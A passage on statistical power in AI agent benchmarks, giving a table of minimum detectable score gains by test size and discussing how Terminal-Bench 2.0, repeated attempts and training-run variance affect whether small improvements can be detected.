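| TBLite | 100 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 19.8 |
| Chemistry questions | 200 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 14.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| A larger test | 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
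| A much larger test | 4,000 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Small agents score around 10% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a single paired test can reliably detect only gains of about nine points or more. In *Endless Terminals*, RL took the fine-tuned agent from one solved task to six. Even if the agent still solved the original task after RL, the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.06.

Ten attempts per task might lower the smallest detectable gain on Terminal-Bench from nine points to about five, if they helped as much as in Miller's example. The benchmark's published confidence intervals can look narrower because, as Wang points out, they measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same 89 tasks. None of the figures in the table include variation between training runs, so a gain from a single training run must be even larger to be detectable.
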